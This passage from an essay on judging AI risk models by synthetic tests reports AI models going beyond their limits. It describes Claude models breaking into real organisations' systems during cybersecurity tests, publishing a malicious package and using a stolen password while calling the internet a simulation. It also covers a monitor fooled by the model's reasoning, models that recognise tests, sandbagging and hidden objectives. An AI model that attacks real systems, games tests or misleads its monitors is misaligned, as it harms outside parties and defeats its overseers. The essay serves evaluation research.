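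### When a model recognises the test

Sandbox results are also less reliable if a model can tell that it is in a sandbox. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, and found that it correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. To judge whether a model can tell tests from real work, one also needs to know how often it mistakes real work for a test, because a model that called everything a test would score 100 percent.

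Recognition can bias a result in either direction. Suppose two models each take 90 percent of sandbox runs, and 5 percent of real tasks, to be simulations:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions when it assumes a simulation | 40% | 1% |
| Harmful actions when it assumes reality | 2% | 10% |
| Rate in the sandbox | 36.2% | 1.9% |
| Rate in real use | 3.9% | 9.6% |

Model B looks far safer than Model A in the sandbox but is more dangerous in real use. However, if Model A misclassified half of its real tasks as simulations, its rate in real use would rise to 21 percent. Sandbox rates alone cannot show either the reversal between the models or this possible increase.

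The possibility of a Model B makes reassuring results hard to interpret. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed cases of sabotage. Two of the models often refused to take part, and a run in which a model refuses provides no evidence about whether it would have sabotaged the research.

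### Simulations that turned out to be real

In 2026 several models were tested in conditions where they could make the same mistake as Model A. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a longer assessment. In each test, the instructions told the model to find a secret on a fictional company's computer and stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

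Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it. One leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Anthropic took such statements largely at face value in July, but wrote in September that it should not have.

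Its researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas during the incident the model had clearly done so in about 1 percent of its steps. The researchers also replayed the moment just before the model committed to the upload. When the signs of a real system were stronger, the model said the target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead in about 45 percent of runs either way. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped the upload by that route. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to do it in 22 percent of runs.

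A model's stated belief therefore does not reliably predict what it will do, and making sandboxes more realistic may not be enough, because permission can matter more. Claude Opus 4.7 usually acknowledged that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack. In replays, evidence that the company was real hardly changed its behaviour, while a notice forbidding access cut the rate of actions against the company from 69 to 23 percent, and most of the remaining actions only read data. Tests in a sandbox that permits everything would not reveal this difference.

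A single incident can also be falsely reassuring. An internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real, but when Anthropic reran that moment many times, the model stopped in only about 5 percent of runs.

The incidents show that models can take such actions against real systems, so harmful behaviour in a sandbox is not always play-acting. They also expose a weakness in earlier tests, since Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning. None of those audits had included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and no permitted solution. Huang and colleagues' 400 sandbox cases have the same limit, because researchers can only test situations they think of. At UK AISI, a model in a misconfigured and unsolvable test also ran code on an outside internet service while trying to cheat.

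The incidents do not show how often similar ones occur in ordinary use. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, comprising seven runs. Dividing incidents by transcripts would not give a meaningful rate, because nobody knows how many of the transcripts combined an order to attack, a task that the model could not solve and an open connection. The runs also differed from ordinary use, since few customers ask for a cyberattack and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its products.

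### Replaying the incidents in a sandbox

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models. The difference suggests real improvement, but the rates themselves are hard to interpret. An AI system playing the auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which inflates the rates. In every harmful run, the model had also stated, this time correctly, that at least part of its surroundings was fake.

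Another simulation imitated an attack by OpenAI models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. None of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38 percent of runs. The scenario was therefore not too artificial to elicit an attack, which makes the released models' zero attack rate more informative.

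Anthropic also tried its monitoring system on the original transcripts. The monitor, a Claude model, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because it read the model's reasoning and accepted its claim that the internet was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. Checking a system with a monitor that takes its premises from that system is circular in much the same way as testing a theory in its authors' own simulator.

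### Hiding a flaw for others to find

In a blind auditing game, one team plants a flaw in an AI model and others try to find it without knowing what it is. The design resembles that of the Ebola challenge, with a trained model in place of a simulated outbreak. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, which are programs that score an AI system's answers during training. For example, the model learned that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, and it added chocolate where it did not belong. Three of four teams discovered the objective, and the fourth was the only one without access to the model's internal parameters and training data.

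Because the game was blind, the teams' success is much better evidence than a demonstration by a method's inventors. But every team examined a model that had a hidden objective, so the game could not measure how often auditors would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

In December 2025, UK AISI published a game that tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging. Auditors tried to distinguish models trained to underperform from normal ones, but could not do so reliably. Further training on a correct answer restored the underperforming models' hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved normal models too, so improvement did not prove sandbagging.

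Critics can object that a planted flaw may not resemble a natural one. Marks and colleagues created theirs with special training documents, which auditors could find by searching the data. The self-serving reasoning of Mythos 5 is a natural flaw. Anthropic had full access to the model and its training records and found milder examples of such reasoning, but still could not identify a single root cause. Success in an auditing game may therefore overstate how well auditors would do with a natural flaw.

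The objection applies less to a failed audit. A method that misses a planted flaw is unlikely to be dependable in general, although a team that deliberately hides a flaw may make it harder to find than a natural one. Games could include flaws that developers discovered by accident, such as those in the 2026 incidents, and use auditors who have not read about them, but there are few such cases.

### Testing one link of the chain

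Controlled uplift studies replace one estimate in a risk model with a measurement. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI randomly assigned 100 biologists and students to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4 to answer questions about making a biological threat. Accuracy scores were higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists and 0.25 for students, but neither difference was statistically significant. The study used a model that is now long outdated, and it measured access to information, not the ability to carry out a plan in a laboratory.

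Jackson and colleagues propose comparing a risk model's estimates with the results of such trials before adding those results to the model. Adding them first would count the same results twice, once to inform the model and once to test it. Murray and colleagues plan to go further and register their predictions before the trials take place.

The smaller the predicted effect, the more people a trial needs to test it. Suppose 25 percent of people can complete a step without AI. If the risk model predicts 60 percent with AI, a trial with about 28 people in each group has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If it predicts 30 percent, the trial needs about 1,250 in each group for the same chance. Few trials would be big enough to detect such small effects, which can still multiply across several steps into a large increase in risk.

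Uplift studies also test the part of the model where human and simulated experts already agree fairly well. In the ransomware scenario, they disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and no trial with volunteers can measure how many criminals a better AI system will attract. Murray and colleagues suggest looking for evidence of this in security companies' records. One of their models predicts a substantial rise in ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI systems can solve all the tasks in BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws, and they expect the rise to be large enough for these companies to notice. The absence of a rise would count against the model, but a rise would be harder to interpret because AI systems and criminals' methods are changing at the same time.

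## Criteria for changing one's mind after a synthetic test

Few AI risk modellers can yet check their predictions against records like those of security companies, so readers often have to judge a model by its performance in a synthetic environment. The seven criteria below for doing so draw on lessons from several fields, and no standards body has adopted them as a set. Each affects the likelihood ratio of a passed test, which depends on the fixed-outcome probability *s* and on the probabilities that an open test gives a pass when the claim is true (*a*) and when it is false (*b*).

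| Criterion | Effect on the likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 1. The authors state a claim about the world and its purpose | Gives *a* and *b* a definite meaning |
| 2. They name in advance a result that would count against the claim, and it has a real chance of occurring | Keeps *s* and *b* below 1 |
| 3. Other people build the generator, or it draws on separate sources | Lowers *s* |
| 4. The result changes when the authors remove the assumption that carries the claim, and they give evidence for that assumption | Shows where a pass comes from and whether the authors had reason to build it in |
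| 5. Simple baselines and rival frameworks do worse | Lowers *b* |
| 6. The generator reproduces observed facts that nobody used to build it | Separates *a* from *b* |
| 7. The authors report all runs and failures | Stops selection from raising *b* |

The criteria are not equally important, so counting how many a test meets would be a mistake. If the simulator could not have contradicted the claim, *s* is 1 and meeting the other six criteria does not help, but a test that only lacks a baseline can still provide some evidence.

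### Adequate for what?

The philosopher Parker (2017) argues in *Let's not confirm (or falsify) our models* that researchers should test hypotheses about a model, such as whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than try to confirm the model itself. How they measure success then depends on the purpose. In the hospital example, a model that predicts twice the true number of thefts is useless for pricing insurance, but it may still be adequate for choosing between stronger defences and staff training if it ranks them correctly. The average error in predicted losses would be a good measure of the model for pricing insurance, but a poor one for making that choice.

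Parker adds that thinking this way helps to prevent "confidence creep". In AI risk research, for example, a simulation might show that a program computes its equations correctly, a paper's abstract might then call the model validated, and a policymaker might go on to treat its loss estimates as forecasts.

Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, asks modellers to specify the model's purpose, performance criteria and context before validation begins. He found that ecologists' most common mistake was not stating their criteria. For Rykiel, validating a model shows that it is acceptable for a particular use, not that it is true, and the model needs to be validated again if the context changes. A model can therefore be validated for forecasting even if scientists reject its causal explanation. Likewise, the loss-of-control score could predict failures in sandboxes even if the three-factor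 theory behind it is wrong.

Medical device makers face a similar demand when they use simulations to support an application to the US Food and Drug Administration. According to the FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), a public briefing on the agency's guidance, they should begin with a precise question about the real world, not the model. "Is the device safe?" is too broad; a better question is whether an implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst load that doctors expect. For AI agents, a suitable question might be whether firms that use the same model have serious failures in the same week more often than firms that do not. "Does the simulated fleet fail together?" would not qualify, because it is only about the simulator.

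### Plans, failures and preregistration

The second criterion requires authors to promise to accept a bad result and to explain how their simulator could produce one. Nagaraj and Lee could not have given such an explanation for their main effect, because any positive correlation between agents guaranteed it.

Statisticians have a standard scheme for planning simulations, which *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* calls ADEMP: aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands (the quantities to estimate), methods and performance measures. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* turns the scheme into a template for preregistration, in which researchers record their plan before they start. A plan for an AI sandbox could state how many scenarios the team will write, what counts as a failure and how low a correlation would count against the theory.

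Preregistration protects a simulation less well than a clinical trial, because researchers can run the simulation privately first and register the plan afterwards. Taking the random seed, the number that starts the program's random draws, from a future lottery proves that the reported run came after the lottery, but in a study with thousands of repetitions, a private run with another seed would have given almost the same answer. It is safer to base the data generator on real data that the researchers can open only after registering, or to let another team hold the generator until then.

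Pawel and colleagues list 20 questionable practices in simulation studies, some of which they used to promote a method they had invented. Others include adjusting the settings of one's own method while leaving a competitor's at the default, switching to a measure of success that favors one's method, adding repetitions until a difference appears, and trying several rules for handling runs in which a method gives no answer. Pawel and colleagues accept that repeated adjustment is part of finding out how a method works. It misleads mainly when researchers report only the results they hoped for, so under the seventh criterion researchers may make changes but must keep a complete log.

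The log should include discarded cases. Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues (2024) point out in *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* that researchers testing a device on simulated patients could remove some of them during the study, for instance because a patient's body behaves in an impossible way. Such removals may be sensible, but researchers could also use them to exclude patients for whom the device fails. They could do the same in an AI sandbox by dropping runs in which an agent "misunderstood" its task.

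A synthetic test can be circular even if researchers register their plan, follow it exactly and report every run, because the simulator they registered may be unable to produce results that contradict their model.

### Where the support comes from

Under the fourth criterion, authors should create a simulated world in which their claim is false. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulator, setting the correlation between agents to zero would do this by removing the extra loss from a shared model. The simulator can therefore distinguish a world where the claim is true from one where it is false, but only evidence about the correlation between real agents can show which is closer to the real world.

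If the result had still appeared without the assumption, it would not have been evidence for the assumption. It might still support another claim. For example, limits on single episodes miss joint failures at every value of the correlation, so this finding needs no evidence about the correlation's size.

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted modellers to keep a register of the assumptions behind each parameter, with the evidence and level of confidence for each. They wanted the register to help with maintaining models, since a new type of attack or a more capable AI system can make an old assumption false. It would also let readers find the assumption a result depends on without searching the code.

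Baselines matter because a claim can be false in several ways, and *b* is an average over all of them. Suppose that if the loss-of-control theory is false, there is a 50 percent chance that a general tendency to comply with harmful requests explains the models' behaviour. If that tendency would produce a pass 90 percent of the time and the other possibilities 20 percent of the time, *b* is 55 percent. With *a* at 90 percent and *s* at zero, the likelihood ratio is 1.6. If a direct measure of compliance predicts failures much worse than the score does, readers can largely dismiss this rival explanation. *b* then falls towards 20 percent and the ratio rises towards 4.5.

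The sixth criterion deals with generators that are open but irrelevant, in which a false theory is as likely to pass as a true one. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe a proposal for combining simulated and real clinical trials in which the weight of the simulated trial depends on how well the two agree. AI researchers could similarly weight sandboxes by how well they reproduce observed facts that are relevant to the claim being tested. If the claim is about whether agents fail together, a simulator should get no extra weight for matching the number of customer sessions per day.

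### What existing standards require about independence

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for medical device simulations, in 2018. Under the standard, evidence should be more rigorous when a decision relies heavily on the model and when a wrong decision would do serious harm. *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* lists the factors that users have to assess, including code quality, numerical error, the model's form and inputs, the test samples and conditions, and the relevance of the tests to the intended use. None of the listed factors concerns who built the model or ran the tests.

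The FDA's guidance, which builds on V&V 40, defines validation as testing a model against data independent of those used to build it. It treats a good fit after calibration as a separate kind of evidence that is often only complementary. Under the guidance, makers should argue that their evidence will be adequate before they collect it, ideally discuss the plan with the agency, and make the argument again with the results. They may run the tests themselves, but the regulator who judges the tests has no stake in the product. The guidance covers models built on physical or biological mechanisms and excludes purely statistical and machine-learning models.

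NASA (2024) is more explicit about both the comparison and the reviewers. Its standard for models and simulations grades validation from 0 to 4:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient |
| 1 | The concept is sound and suits the problem |
| 2 | Results agree with measurements from a similar system |
| 3 | Results agree with measurements from the real system in a representative environment |
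| 4 | Results agree with measurements from the real system in actual operation, over its full range |

From level 2 upwards, a more detailed simulation can replace the measurements, but only if it has reached the same level itself. Simulations can therefore be used to validate one another only if the chain ends in a measurement. A theory tested only in its authors' own simulator would score at most 1. NASA also advises against combining grades for different factors, so flawless code cannot make up for missing validation.

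Technical reviews have their own scale. Level 3 requires a favourable review by independent experts, and level 4 also requires independent reviewers to reproduce the validation results. NASA requires projects to record the results of any reviews, but does not require them to hold reviews.

US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on financial models in April 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, recommends "effective challenge" by experts who understand the model, have "sufficient independence" to remain objective and have enough influence to get it changed. The regulators write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how a bank organises its departments. They also recommend comparing a model's output with real outcomes,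 which they consider a useful check on expert judgement in models that rely heavily on it.

These are recommendations, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring them. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models, but it could still cover a bank's statistical model of losses from AI agents.

Neither ADEMP nor preregistration requires any kind of independence, although Pawel and colleagues want journals and funders to encourage neutral comparisons. Jackson and colleagues report a stricter view from workshop participants, who held that no organisation should provide services to a model's developers and later audit them.

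Independent data and independent reviewers both help, but neither ensures that the test and the model rest on different assumptions. An outside reviewer who also believes that air resistance is negligible would approve the airless simulator of a falling basketball. The bank regulators come closest to addressing this problem when they warn that a shared assumption, data source or method can make several models go wrong at once. The third criterion therefore depends partly on sources, because an outsider who takes every number from the authors' earlier papers has not built a separate generator.

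### Internal quality metrics

Because AI risk modellers lack records of catastrophes, the workshop participants proposed internal quality metrics as a proxy for external validity. One is sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the result changes when an input changes. Another is the stability of Shapley values, which credit each input with its average contribution to the model's output across every order in which the inputs could be added. Jackson and colleagues reason that an error in an input matters less if changing that input barely changes the result, and that if the inputs also keep the same order of importance when different experts supply them, the model is at least coherent. They acknowledge that neither property guarantees that the model represents real risk accurately.

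"Proxy" is still too strong a word. The hospital model multiplies its inputs, so raising any one of them by 10 percent raises the predicted thefts by 10 percent. The ranking of inputs by importance therefore depends on how wide a range the experts give for each one. Two panels that have read the same industry reports will probably give similar ranges and produce the same ranking. That ranking would be just as stable if the model left out thieves who buy stolen passwords.

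A test can also mislead when it shows no effect. Raising the correlation between agents broke none of Nagaraj and Lee's limits, because the limits applied to one episode at a time. A modeller who relied on this check might wrongly conclude that the correlation hardly matters.

A good internal score is very weak evidence that a model is accurate, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because wrong models can be as stable as right ones. A bad score is more useful, because a model cannot yet support a choice between safeguards if the safeguard it recommends changes whenever an uncertain input moves slightly within its range.

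### The criteria applied to four cases

The last row of the table gives rough judgements of *s*, not measurements.

| Criterion | AI agents and financial stability | Loss-of-control score | Ebola forecasting challenge | Past climate projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim and purpose | Partly: figures are illustrative | Clear for sandboxes, less so for real losses of control | Yes: compare forecasting methods | Yes: global temperature |
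| 2. Adverse result possible | Not for the main result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Separate generator | No | Partly: the authors did not write the AI models' behaviour | Yes: the organisers built it | Yes: the real climate |
| 4. Key assumption removed and supported | Effect disappears at zero correlation, but no data support 0.55 | No | Partly: four different outbreaks | Not needed |
| 5. Baselines and rivals | No rival theory | No baseline for capability or compliance | Competing methods | Forecast of no change |
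| 6. Unused facts reproduced | No | No | Not established | Not needed |
| 7. All runs reported | Unclear | Unclear | Organisers scored the forecasts | Misses included |
| Rough *s* | Almost 1 | Low for similar sandboxes, high for real losses of control | Low for comparing methods | Close to 0 |

The climate projections do best because they were tested against the real climate rather than a generator's output. The Ebola challenge has a low *s* for comparing methods, but a health ministry choosing a method for a real epidemic should pay more attention to the sixth row.

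For the financial simulation, the second row alone determines how much readers can learn about real fleets from the main result.

The loss-of-control study would be the easier of the two AI studies to improve. It could add the missing baselines and include new scenarios, written from incident reports by another team that hasn't seen the 13 aspects. A high correlation on these scenarios would be much better evidence about behaviour outside the original sandbox.

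### One update from 20 percent

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that firms sharing an AI model suffer serious failures together at least three times as often as other firms. The claim then passes a synthetic test. If the result was not fixed in advance, a true claim had a 90 percent chance of passing and a false one 20 percent.

With *s* at 0.1, the likelihood ratio is

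(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.91/0.28 = 3.25

Multiplying the odds by 3.25 gives 0.81, or a probability of 45 percent. With *s* at 0.9, the ratio is 0.99/0.92, or 1.08, and the probability rises only to 21 percent. The table adds two tests that have a low *s* but fail another criterion.

| Test | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0.1 | 3.25 | 45% |
| *s* = 0.1, authors try up to three times and report the best result | 1.85 | 32% |
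| *s* = 0.1, a false claim passes 60% of open tests because a rival explanation predicts the same result | 1.42 | 26% |
| *s* = 0.9 | 1.08 | 21% |

A separate generator is therefore not enough if the authors hide failures or ignore a good rival. A failed test would reduce the probability to 3 percent in both the first and the last row, if the code is correct. The ceiling of 1/*s* also limits how much a passed test can raise the probability. At *s* = 0.9, passing even a test that no false claim could pass when the outcome was open would leave the probability below 22 percent.

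### Are the criteria too strict?

Risk modellers can meet these criteria even for a catastrophe that has never happened. Without any outcome data, they can name an adverse result, swap generators with a rival team, add baselines and publish every run. Only the sixth criterion always requires observations, and these need not be of the catastrophe. Data on small failures, for example, could show whether a simulator links the failures of different firms realistically.

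Medical device makers have a comparable problem. A metal implant can heat up during a magnetic resonance scan, and the FDA notes that it is very difficult to validate predictions of this heating with clinical data. Makers can instead test the model behind the predictions in a bench experiment, which doesn't fully reproduce conditions in a patient but does heat a real implant. A controlled trial of one step in an attack is a similar test for an AI risk model.

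The objection is partly right, because for some claims about unprecedented events, no available synthetic test will justify a large change of mind. But loosening the standard would only mean treating a ratio of 1.08 as if it were 3.25, without adding any evidence. A weak test also leaves the earlier probability almost unchanged, so a reader who had good reasons to worry before the simulation still has them afterwards.

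Even partial independence lowers *s* and makes a pass stronger evidence, so the criteria do not require full independence. This answers the objection that full independence is impossible because AI researchers read the same papers and often test the same few models. Some shared assumptions, such as the rules of arithmetic, are harmless, but a test of whether agents fail together should not take the correlation between their failures from the theory under test.

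Outsiders can also build a bad test, such as a simulation so unrealistic that even a true theory would fail in it. This lowers *a*, and a failure is then only weak evidence against the theory. Outsiders should therefore also have to give evidence for their assumptions, and both teams could agree on the generator's main features before either sees a result.

### Belief and precaution

Whether a test should change someone's mind is a separate question from whether a precaution is worthwhile. Suppose the regulator could require firms to keep a backup model from another developer, at a cost of $10 million, and that this would prevent a $100 million loss if the claim about shared failures is true. On average, the requirement saves more than it costs if the claim has more than a 10 percent chance of being true, so a regulator who puts the chance at 20 percent can justify it without any simulation.

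A pass with *s* at 0.9 raises the probability to 21 percent, which does not change the decision. A failure would reduce it to 3 percent and make the requirement hard to defend. If the backup cost $40 million, the break-even probability would be 40 percent, and a pass would justify the requirement with *s* at 0.1 but not at 0.9. High stakes do not make a circular test better evidence, though regulators who consider some losses irreversible may reasonably act at lower probabilities.

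NASA and the FDA demand more rigour from a simulation when a wrong decision could kill someone, whereas advocates of precaution want to act on less evidence when the possible harm is great. These positions are compatible if the simulation is used to argue for allowing something dangerous. A developer who cites a sandbox test as proof that an AI system is safe to release should meet a high standard. A regulator who wants an inexpensive backup can justify it with much weaker evidence, but expensive precautions need more support because they do harm if the danger is not real.

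The purpose also determines which errors are tolerable. Jackson and colleagues write that setting a limit on acceptable risk may call for cautious, upper-bound estimates, whereas lower-bound estimates can be enough for deciding which safeguards to try first. Workshop participants thought many current methods may in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. If the numbers for those scenarios are sound, an estimate above the break-even point justifies a precaution, but an estimate below it does not show that the precaution is unnecessary, because including the missing scenarios could raise the estimate above that point.
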